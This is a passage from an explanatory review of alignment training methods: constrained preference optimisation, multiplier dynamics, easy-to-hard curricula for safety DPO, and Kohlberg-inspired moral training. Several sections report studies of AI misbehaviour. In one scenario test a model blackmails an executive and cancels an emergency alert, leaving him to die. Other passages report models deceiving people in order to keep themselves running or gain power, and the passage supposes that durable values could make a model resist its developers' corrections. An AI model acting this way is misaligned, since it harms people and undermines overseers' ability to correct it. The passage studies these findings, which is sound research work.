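where p and q are the response's chances of winning on the primary and secondary objectives, and τ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference.

Suppose one response has a 0.8 chance of being helpful and a 0.3 chance of being harmless, another has chances of 0.4 and 0.9, and τ is 0.2. When λ is 0.5, the formula favours the first response by a factor of 1.65. Raising λ to 1 makes it favour the second by a factor of 2.72.

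Training repeats four steps:

1. It makes a deliberately low estimate of each secondary win rate, because a finite dataset can make a policy look better than it is.
2. It raises the multipliers of objectives whose estimates are below their floors and lowers the others.
3. It recalculates the factor for each response.
4. It trains the model to imitate the responses in the data, giving more weight to those with larger factors.

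The table shows helpfulness, then harmlessness, averaged over five runs. MODPO is a form of DPO that uses a weighted sum of rewards, and PARM trains one reward model that accepts different preferences. Results for both comparison methods are from their best preference settings.

| Model | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.41 |
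| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO beat the weighted sum on both objectives for every model. Its lead over PARM is less certain, since the standard deviations range from 0.01 to 0.06. With humour as a third objective, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humour (0.22 against 0.17) but lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23).

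MOPO's floors are also weaker than fixed minimums. Because Agnihotri and colleagues do not know suitable values in advance, they reset each floor at regular intervals to a fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved. If that fraction is 0.9 and the model's win rate is 0.60, the floor is 0.54. If the win rate then drops to 0.54, the next floor is about 0.49. The method limits how fast a secondary objective can decline, but it does not hold the objective to a fixed standard. MOPO also replaces its reference model at each reset, so part of the improvement may come from that replacement.

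### Why multipliers can cycle

A multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, so it can overshoot. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), the thesis that includes MOPO, notes that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or enforce their constraints weakly.

The simplest example is the function f(x, m) = xm. Let x be how far harm is above the limit, and m how far the multiplier is above its correct value. Training lowers f by changing x and raises it by changing m. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

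new x = x − 0.1m

new m = m + 0.1x

The solution is x = 0 and m = 0. Training starts with too much harm (x = 1) and the correct multiplier (m = 0). The optimistic method in the right half of the table replaces each current value in the updates with a forecast, twice the current value minus the previous one:

new x = x − 0.1(2m − previous m)

new m = m + 0.1(2x − previous x)

| Step | Ordinary x | Ordinary m | Distance from solution | Optimistic x | Optimistic m | Distance from solution |
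|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.005 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.200 | 1.010 | 0.980 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.299 | 1.015 | 0.950 | 0.296 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.940 | 0.396 | 1.020 | 0.911 | 0.388 | 0.990 |

Under the ordinary update, the squared distance from the solution is multiplied by 1.01 at every step, so the distance grows by about 0.5 per cent. The multiplier rises as long as harm is above the limit, so it is near its peak when harm reaches the limit after about 16 steps, and it pushes the model into excessive caution. A full cycle takes about 63 steps. If the multiplier's update instead uses the new x, x and the multiplier circle the solution at a roughly constant distance.

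After an initial period, the optimistic update shrinks the distance by about 0.5 per cent a step. After 100 steps, the distance is 0.61, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary update.

This example leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and that penalty damps the cycle. If f is xm + 0.1x², the ordinary update also moves about 0.5 per cent closer to the solution at each step. Whether multipliers cycle in a real run therefore depends on the step sizes and the strength of the penalty.

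Reinforcement learning researchers have other remedies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes multipliers that also respond to the current violation and to how fast it is changing, an idea borrowed from industrial controllers. The optimistic update is closely related because its corrections to the multiplier sum over time to a term proportional to the current violation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further options, such as an extra penalty that grows with the square of the violation.

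### What the optimistic method proves and shows

Standard theory often covers only the average of all the models produced during training, but developers deploy the last one. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) prove a result about the last model in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. If training can choose any policy, an upper bound on the optimistic method's distance from the best policy and the correct multipliers shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

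The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, that all scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every allowed response at least some minimum probability. It also needs suitable step sizes.

For a network with parameters, the result is weaker. The last model approaches a region around the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability. The result also assumes that small parameter changes cause small changes in log-probability, and that the network itself can meet the limits with some margin. For language models, the minimum probability is very small. Even if every token has a probability of one half, a 100-token response has a probability below one in 10³⁰, so the region could be too large for the guarantee to mean much in practice.

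In a problem with two possible responses, the optimistic method converged while the ordinary one kept oscillating. Li, Ju and Shroff then trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier and trained the language model with standard PPO. The optimistic run met the safety limit and scored higher than the ordinary method on both helpfulness and safety.

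They chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. Their learning rate for the model was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and their multiplier step was 12 to 50 times as large. The experiment shows that optimism helps when training is already unstable, but it does not show a benefit at Safe RLHF's settings. The scores also came from the same models that guided the training.

### Objections to limits

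Somebody still has to choose the limit, and that choice is a value judgement because each limit corresponds to some weight. Dai and colleagues set theirs by hand, at an average cost of 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, and few people could say what −3 means. But people may find a maximum rate of harmful answers easier to debate than an exchange rate between two scores. The complaint that adaptive weights replace the developer's judgement also doesn't apply to a fixed limit, because the developer's standard stays the same as the weight changes.

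How well the limit works depends on how accurately the cost is measured. The cost model in Safe RLHF classified 95.6 per cent of test answers correctly in the first round and about 85 per cent in the next two. Later training without the limit can also undo its effects.

A more serious objection is that an average can hide rare, severe harms. If 99 answers each have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 90, the average is −3.06, which meets a limit of −3. In the painkiller example, the policy that met the floor of 0.6 on average still gave answers below it 60 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different problem, that a finite sample can make the average look safe when it is not.

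*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the rare harms directly. Its method, RAD, ranks the trained model's answers by cost, does the same for the reference model's, compares the two rankings position by position, and requires a minimum total improvement. A developer can make the worst answers count most. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the version that counts only the worst answers produced 97 per cent safe responses, against 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 55 per cent for the model before either method was applied. But its answers had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's and were less helpful.

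The version that counted all positions equally produced 92 per cent safe responses, compared with 88 per cent for one that focused on a single position. The requirement adds up the improvements and leaves out any positions that get worse, so it guarantees a lower overall risk only if no position gets worse.

Finally, the limits may be impossible to meet together. If the painkiller answers had to average at least 0.8 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, no mixture of the two answers would qualify. At least one multiplier would then keep rising, and any objective without a floor, such as brevity, would lose almost all its influence. Under Safe RLHF's formula the growth would accelerate, because larger multipliers grow faster. A multiplier that never settles can show the developer that the limits conflict, but somebody must still decide which one to relax. MOPO mostly avoids this problem by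 basing its floors on levels the model has already reached, but this allows the standard to fall.

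## Staged training from easier to harder material

A developer can also keep the objectives' weights fixed and plan the order of the training material. Yoshua Bengio, Jérôme Louradour, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston introduced this approach, called curriculum learning, in 2009. According to Kumar and colleagues, Bengio's team showed that training converges better when examples go from easy to hard than when their order is random.

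A curriculum can order examples for a single objective, such as pairs of safe and unsafe answers, or it can order whole tasks or objectives, such as mathematics before creative writing. Evidence that one kind of ordering helps does not show that the other does. For example, a model might learn to refuse more reliably if it sees the obvious cases first, but a developer could not conclude from this whether to train helpfulness before harmlessness.

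The usual argument for starting with easy examples is that they give clear gradients. When one response is plainly better than the other, different examples push the model's parameters in similar directions, so the batch average is a reliable guide for the update. Harder examples then build on what the model has learned. For example, a model that already refuses explicit requests for help with fraud has less to learn from a request that disguises the same aim.

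Some also argue for training on checkable tasks before tasks scored by a judge. A program either passes its tests or fails them, which makes the reward hard to game, whereas a judge's opinion of a poem is easier to exploit. Supporters of this order want the checkable tasks to establish good behavior before the model trains on rewards that could reinforce bad behavior.

Training on easy material leaves less time for what the model gets wrong. DPO already gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, which works against an easy-first curriculum.

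### How fast to add harder examples

Platanios and colleagues proposed a schedule for machine translation in 2019 that later work on alignment has reused. It ranks the examples from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. At step t of T, the model trains only on examples with a difficulty of at most

c(t) = √((1 − c0²) t/T + c0²)

where c0 is the starting level, or "competence". With c0 at 0.01, the pool grows as follows:

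| Share of training completed | Share of examples in the pool |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 75% | 87% |
| 100% | 100% |

The pool grows more and more slowly, which gives the model time to learn from each new set of harder examples. But the schedule changes the mix of examples as well as their order, because the easy ones are in the pool from the start. If each batch is a random draw from the pool, an example of difficulty d appears about 2(1 − d) times as often as in ordinary training. The easiest tenth of the data then supplies 19 per cent of the training examples, and the hardest tenth only 1 per cent. A gain from this schedule could come from training on easy examples first or from training very little on the hardest ones.

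### From Curri-DPO to Staged-Competence

In 2024 Pattnaik and colleagues applied a curriculum to preference pairs in Curri-DPO, a method for general helpfulness. Each prompt has four responses, which people or GPT-4 rank from best to worst. The best and worst responses form an easy pair, the best and third-best a medium pair, and the best and second-best a hard pair. Training moves from easy to hard pairs in three stages, and the model from each stage becomes the reference model for the next. Kumar and colleagues point out that this ranking only compares pairs for the same prompt, so an "easy" pair for one prompt may be harder than a "hard" pair for another. The pairs within each stage are also in random order.

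Their own method, Staged-Competence, puts every pair on one scale. The starting model first answers each prompt. A small encoder then turns that answer and the pair's two responses into vectors, and the margin is

m = cos(answer, safe response) − cos(answer, unsafe response)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, the margin is 0.3 and the pair is easy, because the model already answers much like the safe response. If they are 0.4 and 0.7, the margin is −0.3 and the pair is hard. Training splits the ranked pairs into three equal groups, runs the square-root schedule within each group, and updates the reference model between groups.

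Updating the reference strengthens the training signal. DPO scales each pair's update by σ(−βr), where r is how far the model has moved towards the better response relative to the reference. With β at 0.1 and r at 10, the scale is 0.27. A new reference resets r to zero and raises the scale to 0.5, which makes the same pair's update almost twice as large. The model can also end up further from where it started, because the penalty measures distance only from the latest reference.

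Kumar and colleagues trained on pairs from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and kept only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs after cleaning. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82 per cent of the preferred responses were themselves unsafe, because the label only marks which of the two responses is safer. In HH-RLHF, 87 per cent of the rejected responses were safe. The models were versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without their built-in safety training, so any safe behaviour had to come from the experiment. Every method ran with three random seeds and the same number of steps, except that Staged-Competence on Yi made four passes through the data per stage instead of five, because a fifth slightly harmed quality.

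On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, the average share of harmful responses fell from 23.5 per cent with ordinary DPO to 9.9 per cent with Staged-Competence. The average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak (attempts to get round a model's safety training) fell from 37.4 to 20.9 per cent. The models still refused almost no harmless requests, so they had not simply learned to refuse everything. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

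On test pairs similar to the training data, the staged models favoured the safe response only one to three points more often than ordinary DPO, so most of the benefit was on unfamiliar requests. Kumar and colleagues stress that the gain was largest for kinds of harm that were rare in training, where harmful responses fell from 29.7 to 7.5 per cent, compared with a fall from 16.5 to 4.4 per cent for common kinds. Proportionally, though, both rates fell by about three quarters.

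Other results, each from a single run, suggest where the method might matter. Its advantage over ordinary DPO grew from 1.6 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 29 points for the 8-billion one. However, when the three main models kept their original safety training, ordinary DPO left few harmful responses for the method to remove, and the largest change on any test was from 6.7 to 3.8 per cent.

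### Order or reference updates?

Kumar and colleagues compared five methods that use different parts of the recipe. The table gives averages over the three models, calculated from the researchers' results. The last column covers the two kinds of jailbreak they tested against all five methods.

| Method | Order of pairs | Reference model | Harmful responses | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
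| Ordinary DPO | Random | Fixed | 23.5% | 34.6% |
| Sequential | Strictly easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Square-root schedule | Fixed | 13.9% | 23.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Updated | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, square-root schedule within each | Updated | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The square-root schedule cut harmful responses by more than nine points, both with a fixed reference (from 23.5 to 13.9) and inside the staged method (from 19.1 to 9.9). Adding stages with reference updates cut them by only about four points, with or without the square-root schedule. On jailbreaks, the schedule improved results by about 11 points and the stages by about 8.

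The four-point difference cannot all be attributed to updating the reference model, because the stages also order the pairs roughly from easy to hard. None of the five methods isolates the update's effect by updating the reference model while training on randomly ordered pairs. Strict ordering with a fixed reference model did nearly as well as Curri-DPO on harmful responses, so the update may have added little there.

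The table also suggests that order may not be the main cause. Sequential and Sqrt-Competence both move from easy to hard with a fixed reference, yet Sqrt-Competence reduced harmful responses by more than twice as much. It keeps returning to easy pairs and draws only about 11 per cent of its examples from the hardest third of the data. Much of the gain may therefore come from the different mix of examples, which would make sense if some pairs are hard because their labels are wrong. Training on the same mix in random order would test this.

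Another useful comparison would be ordinary DPO with a smaller β, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. By the end of training, the log-probability gap between safe and unsafe responses was about 2.5 times as large with Staged-Competence as with ordinary DPO. Some of Staged-Competence's resistance to jailbreaks may come from moving further from the starting model, which a smaller β would also allow.

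### Updating the reference after enough drift

A control with reference updates and no ordering does exist for general helpfulness. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, ran one while developing a method that they had earlier called 2D-Curri-DPO. The method measures difficulty in two ways:

- For prompt complexity, a model writes ten responses to the prompt, and a separate language model measures how surprising each one is. The more these measurements vary, the more complex the prompt.
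- For distinguishability, a judge scores both responses in the pair. The smaller the gap, the harder the pair.

Splitting each measure into thirds gives a grid of nine cells, and each training stage uses one cell. The most successful fixed paths cross the grid diagonally, so both kinds of difficulty rise together. Each stage also repeats some pairs from the previous cell, and the number repeated is a fifth of the current cell's size.

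The reference model changes when the trained model has drifted far enough from it, whatever the stage. Every 100 steps, the algorithm checks a running estimate of the KL divergence between the two, based on the average of

log π(y | x) − log πref(y | x)

over the last 100 batches. If the estimate is above 0.05, the current model becomes the new reference. A lower threshold updates the reference so often that the target keeps shifting, while a higher one leaves it out of date. Thresholds of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10 gave scores of 8.42, 8.48 and 8.35 on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten.

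The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over five seeds. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests.

| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 | 35.2% |
| Nine stages with randomly assigned pairs | 8.08 | 34.5% |
| Ordered by prompt complexity | 8.12 | 35.9% |
| Ordered by distinguishability | 8.28 | 38.5% |
| Ordered by both | 8.48 | 41.2% |
| Model chooses the next cell | 8.52 | 41.8% |

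The run with randomly assigned pairs had the same stages, repetition and reference-update rule as the curriculum run, but did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. A second dataset and model gave the same pattern. This is good evidence that order can help by itself, and that reference updates do not explain the gain here. Whether order helps in safety training remains open. The result also contrasts with the finding by Gorbatovski and colleagues that updating the reference improved summaries without any curriculum. In a blind comparison on 300 prompts, people preferred the two-measure curriculum 58.3 per cent of the time and ordinary DPO 27.0 per cent.

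The results fit less well with the argument about clear gradients. Li, Geng and colleagues found that gradients varied about three times as much on complex prompts as on simple ones. If noisy gradients were the main problem, ordering by prompt complexity should have helped a lot, but alone it made almost no difference. Ordering by distinguishability did help, although the paper's measurements, as labelled, show less gradient noise for close pairs than for clear ones. Combining the two orders worked better than using either alone, and the gradient argument does not fully explain why.

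In the last row of the table, the algorithm chooses the path during training. After each stage, it checks how much the loss has just fallen on held-out pairs from every unvisited cell, and moves to the cell with the largest fall. The resulting path scored close to the best fixed diagonal, and the difference was within the variation between seeds. The curriculum also helped when the researchers replaced DPO with GRPO, where the fixed diagonal path raised the MT-Bench score from 8.28 to 8.55.

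### Choosing examples when there are several rewards

With several objectives, "easy" is ambiguous because a model may already answer a prompt truthfully but not helpfully. *MRACL* (Liu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores every prompt separately on each objective. The method chooses which prompts to train on but keeps the objective weights fixed, so its curriculum is one of examples rather than objectives. SPARD adapted both the objective weights and the data, and an order emerged from the model's progress.

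Before training, the model writes four responses to each prompt, and a larger model scores them on every objective. The average scores across all prompts serve as an estimate of the model's current ability. Each prompt then gets a priority number

S = (1 − t/T) D + (t/T) P − γE

and prompts with lower numbers are more likely to enter the next batch. D is the distance between the prompt's scores and the overall average. P is small when the scores are low but evenly balanced. E is large when the prompt's scores have recently risen, and γ sets how much this counts. The algorithm also favours prompts that it has rarely used, and updates a prompt's scores whenever it trains on it.

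Suppose the average scores for truthfulness and helpfulness are both 6 out of 10, and no scores have changed recently. With the constants from the paper, three invented prompts have these values:

| Prompt scores | D, which dominates early | P, which dominates late |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness 6, helpfulness 5 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Truthfulness 2, helpfulness 2 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Truthfulness 9, helpfulness 2 | 5.0 | 7.6 |

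Training starts with prompts of typical difficulty, like the one in the first row, and moves towards those that the model handles badly on every objective. Liu, Huo and colleagues never put the unbalanced prompt first because they want to avoid examples that improve one objective at the expense of another. But prompts on which objectives conflict may be the ones a developer most wants the model to handle well.

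In the MRACL experiments, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 15,000 prompts with equally weighted rewards for truthfulness, helpfulness, expression of uncertainty and instruction following. MRACL converged 1.62 times as fast as DUMP, the strongest earlier curriculum method, and 2.55 times as fast as training without a curriculum. Scoring the prompts beforehand offset some of the time saved, since it took about two hours, compared with ten hours for a full training run.

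The final results were closer. After 100 steps, responses from the model trained with MRACL beat those of the untrained model in 63.1 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 60.9 per cent for the best rival curriculum, which keeps only prompts of intermediate difficulty, and 57.4 per cent with no curriculum. In this experiment, starting with easy prompts helped only when the selection kept adjusting to the model, as MRACL's did. A fixed easy-to-hard order reached only 56.9 per cent. Its scores rose quickly for the first 40 steps and then declined as the prompts became harder.

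Liu, Huo and colleagues also swapped the roles of D and P over time, so that training began with low-scoring prompts. The model learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. On a dataset with only two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, MRACL improved helpfulness more than the competing methods did but matched them on harmlessness. The researchers suggest that the method is most useful with three or more objectives.

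### Checkable tasks before open-ended ones

In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set the order of whole tasks, each with its own prompts and reward. Programs must pass tests, and answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions must match known answers. For creative writing, a language model compares each piece with a reference text.

They chose the order by measuring how much training on each task lowers scores on the others. Training the starting model on general questions alone cut its writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, a factor of 0.85. Training on writing alone raised the writing score to 78.3 and barely changed the score on questions. If these factors stay constant, a model trained on writing last should keep a writing score of about 78, while one trained on general questions immediately after writing should drop to about 67. They applied this calculation to all four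 tasks and chose the order code, mathematics, questions, writing, which the predictions ranked second of the 24 possible orders.

The comparison with mixing used the same data and GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The writing figure is a win rate against GPT-4, and the other figures are accuracies.

| Task | Before training | All tasks mixed | One task at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 29.6% | 32.1% | 35.4% |
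| Mathematics | 55.5% | 54.8% | 60.4% |
| General questions | 41.5% | 48.8% | 52.2% |
| Creative writing | 74.2% | 83.0% | 84.2% |

The ordered run scored higher on all four tasks, by an average of 3.4 points. (The 6.2 per cent improvement in the paper's abstract is relative.) The ordered run's lead in mathematics was 5.6 points, but it falls to 3.0 without one small set of contest problems, on which the run led by 19 points.

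Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the benefit of training on writing last partly to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Training on code or mathematics lowered entropy on every task, and training on writing raised it. They imitated these effects by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model samples its responses. Training on general questions at a temperature of 1.2 gave 13.9 per cent accuracy on those questions, compared with 51.4 per cent at 1.0. This suggests that learning to write first could make the model too random to learn factual tasks well.

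Training on writing alone at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1.0 raised the writing score from 78.3 to 82.5, close to the 84.2 of the ordered run. Lowering the temperature may therefore provide most of the writing gain that came from the earlier tasks. Each prompt in the experiment also has a single task with its own reward, so the results do not show how to order objectives that apply to the same response, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

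Mixing tasks is also a stronger alternative to staged training than the interference between tasks might suggest. In *Omni-Thinker*, the mixed run did better at writing than a run trained only on writing. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on a uniform mix of six reasoning domains gave better results in every domain than training on any single one. A curriculum that chose domains by how much the model could learn from them and how well that learning transferred to the others did better still. Because this curriculum adapts its choices during training, its success does not support a fixed order from checkable to open-ended tasks.

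Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a response, to train a model called Rubicon on constrained tasks before open-ended ones. In an outside comparison, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that the released model, Rubicon-Preview, beat its base model on several tests of open-ended writing and conversation but did worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows precise instructions. The open-ended training may have eroded the constrained skills that came first, or the rewards may never have taught those skills well. Telling these apart would require scores from the end of each stage and a run that trained on the same data mixed together.

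## Moving from general good behaviour to higher-level moral reasoning

Some researchers propose a curriculum for morality itself. A model would first learn ordinary norms, such as telling the truth, keeping promises and not hurting people, and only later learn to reason from principles about cases where those norms conflict. Suppose a user asks for help hiding a serious diagnosis from an elderly relative. Honesty and kindness conflict here, and neither norm determines which should give way.

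The proposal has two training objectives, one that rewards ordinary good behaviour and one that rewards sound reasoning about hard cases. A developer could train on them in separate stages or gradually move weight from the first to the second. Much of the inspiration for this order comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral development as a progression through six stages.

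### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg gave people moral dilemmas and studied the reasons behind their answers. In the best-known one, a man named Heinz cannot afford the only drug that might save his dying wife, and must decide whether to steal it. The reasons in this table are invented for illustration.

| Level | Stage | Main concern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1 | Avoiding punishment | He shouldn't steal it, because he would go to prison. |
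| Pre-conventional | 2 | Self-interest | He should steal it if he would rather risk prison than live alone. |
| Conventional | 3 | Other people's expectations | He should steal it, because a good husband would. |
| Conventional | 4 | Law and social order | He shouldn't steal it, because society depends on people obeying the law. |
| Post-conventional | 5 | Rights and the social contract | He should steal it, because property laws exist to serve people and her right to live comes first. |
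| Post-conventional | 6 | Universal principles | He should steal it, and should do the same for a stranger, because every life has equal worth. |

Kohlberg classified the reasoning behind a choice rather than the choice itself. Someone at Stage 4 could also argue that Heinz should steal the drug, because marriage obliges him to protect his wife.

A paper on models that act as teachers (*EMNLP*, 2025) gives the usual ages as up to 9 for the first level, 9 to 15 for the second and 15 and up for the third. Most adults never make much use of the third. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, put about half of people at Stage 4 and only about a fifth at Stages 5 and 6.

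Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that Kohlberg's scheme ranks abstract justice above care for particular people, and so undervalues a way of reasoning that she found more often among women. Kohlberg's original study had followed only boys. Other critics see a Western bias in a scale that places individual rights above duties to family and community. The evidence for Stage 6 is weak, and Kohlberg's later scoring manual left it out because so few people clearly reached it.

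Training a model to reason at a higher stage does not guarantee better answers, since a person can reason from universal principles to a terrible conclusion. The stages also describe how children develop over years of experience. A language model reads arguments from all six stages mixed together during pretraining, so it may not need to learn them in the human order.

### The case for learning norms first

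The proposal doesn't depend on Kohlberg being right. Its supporters argue that principled reasoning needs material to work on. A model cannot weigh honesty against kindness in the diagnosis case unless it recognises that hiding the truth is a kind of deception and that the news could cause distress. One detailed version of the proposal therefore has four phases:

1. The model learns basic concepts such as harm, care, trust and coercion.
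2. It sees the same moral patterns in many settings, until it can recognise manipulation even when it looks like help.
3. It works through cases where norms conflict, including some with no fully satisfactory answer.
4. It learns from examples of capable, restrained characters, so that its judgements form a consistent whole.

A model that learns moral concepts early might also learn more about morality from later training text. Novels and histories, for example, are full of betrayal, sacrifice and forgiveness.

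Some evidence suggests that timing matters in pretraining. In January 2026 Sam, Goyal and colleagues reported an experiment that kept the safety material the same and changed only when the model saw it. The model was often most robust when the material was introduced between 20 and 60 per cent of the way through, after a short initial phase on safe text, and the benefit was clearest after later fine-tuning. But the experiment did not compare simple norms with principled reasoning.

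Another argument is that norms alone have limits. Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in two nearly identical scenarios where its goal was to serve American interests. When it could pursue that goal by blackmailing an executive, it did so in 4 per cent of trials. When it could do so by cancelling an emergency alert and leaving the executive to die, it did so in 58 per cent. A model that ranked harms sensibly should have been far more reluctant to kill than to blackmail. The model may have treated cancelling an alert as more passive than sending a threat, but it would still have failed to weigh the consequences.

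Supporters also expect values to last longer if the model has examined the reasons for them. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview whether it endorsed the document that sets out its intended values, the model pointed out that any model trained on such a document might endorse it, so its endorsement could be worthless. Someone could use that doubt to argue the model out of its values, and a model that had worked through the reasons for its values might resist better.

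However, guided reasoning is itself a form of training, so the same doubt could apply to conclusions a model reaches that way. A model with values durable enough to resist bad arguments for changing them may also resist its developers when they try to correct a mistake.

### Vertical Moral Growth

*Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, by Taichiro Endo of Tokyo Gakugei University, is the main attempt to train a model on Kohlberg's scheme. Endo argues that feedback differs in quality as well as in content. Ordinary preference training averages the judgements of people who reason at different stages, which can dilute the best reasoning. Endo's method uses only Stage 6 answers, on the theory that universal principles apply in new situations and leave fewer loopholes than rules do.

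GPT-4o wrote the 50 training dilemmas, which range from environmental justice to AI governance, and a specialist in adult development checked them. A model answers each dilemma, grades its own answer against Kohlberg's stages, and rewrites it at Stage 6. After experts check the rewritten answers, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate those answers, and DPO trains it to prefer them to its first attempts.

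Two trained reviewers scored the models on 20 new dilemmas. Endo also gave each model 40 prompts that assigned it a persona with permission to deceive people in order to protect itself or gain power. A response counted as deceptive if the model went along with this.

| Model | Average stage before | Average stage after | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 4.7 | 6.0 | 12.5% |
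| GPT-4o, English | 4.9 | 6.0 | 22.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 5.1 | 5.6 | 87.5% |
| Llama3-3B | 5.0 | 5.8 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 | 5.7 | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 | 5.8 | 50.0% |

Every model's stage of moral reasoning rose, but deception did not consistently fall. GPT-4o's deception rate fell from 62.5 per cent in Japanese and from 45 per cent in English, while the Llama models stayed highly deceptive. The rates for the two Qwen models rose from 22.5 and 40 per cent, although the larger model's increase was not statistically significant. Some of Qwen's answers used the language of universal justice to defend plans for gaining influence.

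The best result, an 80 per cent fall from only 50 dilemmas, was for GPT-4o in Japanese. In English the rate halved, with a p-value of about 0.06 on the significance test Endo used. Endo suggests that GPT-4o did better because OpenAI's service probably retrains the whole model, whereas Endo trained only a small set of added parameters for the Llama and Qwen models. GPT-4o also wrote the Stage 6 answers used as targets, so it was learning from text in its own style. Endo acknowledges both problems.

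The experiment also does not show that Stage 6 reasoning caused the improvement. Researchers could test this by training GPT-4o on 50 careful Stage 4 answers, which reject deception because it breaks laws and duties. If deception fell just as much, Stage 6 reasoning would have added no further reduction.

The effect on other abilities is also unclear. Endo compared answers to 15 everyday questions and found them as helpful as before or better. But the 2025 version of the work, *Vertical Moral Growth*, reports catastrophic forgetting in Llama3-70B.

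The method aims at Stage 6 from the start, with models that already average between 4.5 and 5.1, so despite its name it does not test growth through stages. A test of the progression would compare a model trained on ordinary norms and then on principled reasoning with one trained on both together, using the same data and amount of training. Researchers have not yet published such an experiment, either with separate stages or with gradually shifting weights.

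### Moral theories as sources of weights

The proposal also needs a way to weight the moral objectives. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty suggest using credences, which are degrees of belief in different moral theories. Someone might give 60 per cent credence to utilitarianism, which favours the action with the best overall consequences, and 40 per cent to a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules and duties.

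Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turn this idea into a reward. If theory i has credence Ci and gives an action the score Wi, the simplest reward is

R = C1 W1 + C2 W2 + … + CK WK

This is a sum weighted by credences. It works only if the theories score actions on a common scale, and nobody knows how many units of utilitarian benefit equal one broken duty.

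Their trolley problem shows why this matters. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. The agent can push a large man in front of it, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Everyone harmed counts under the utilitarian theory, while only harm that the agent causes counts under the deontological theory, in which pushing is much worse than diverting.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Equal credences | Equal credences, deontological scores × 10 |
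|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | −20.5 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −6.0 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

With the original scores, the agent diverts the trolley whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between 25 and 75 per cent. Multiplying every deontological score by ten does not change what deontology recommends, but the agent now does nothing when its credences are equal.

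Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not its scale. In one method, Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory and has a limited supply of votes. This removes the scale problem, but the agents learn to vote tactically. In the trolley problem, the agent for the theory with the higher credence got its first choice, and the compromise of diverting the trolley never won.

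Their other method, variance voting, chooses the action with the highest value of

C1 (Q1 − μ1)/σ1 + … + CK (QK − μK)/σK

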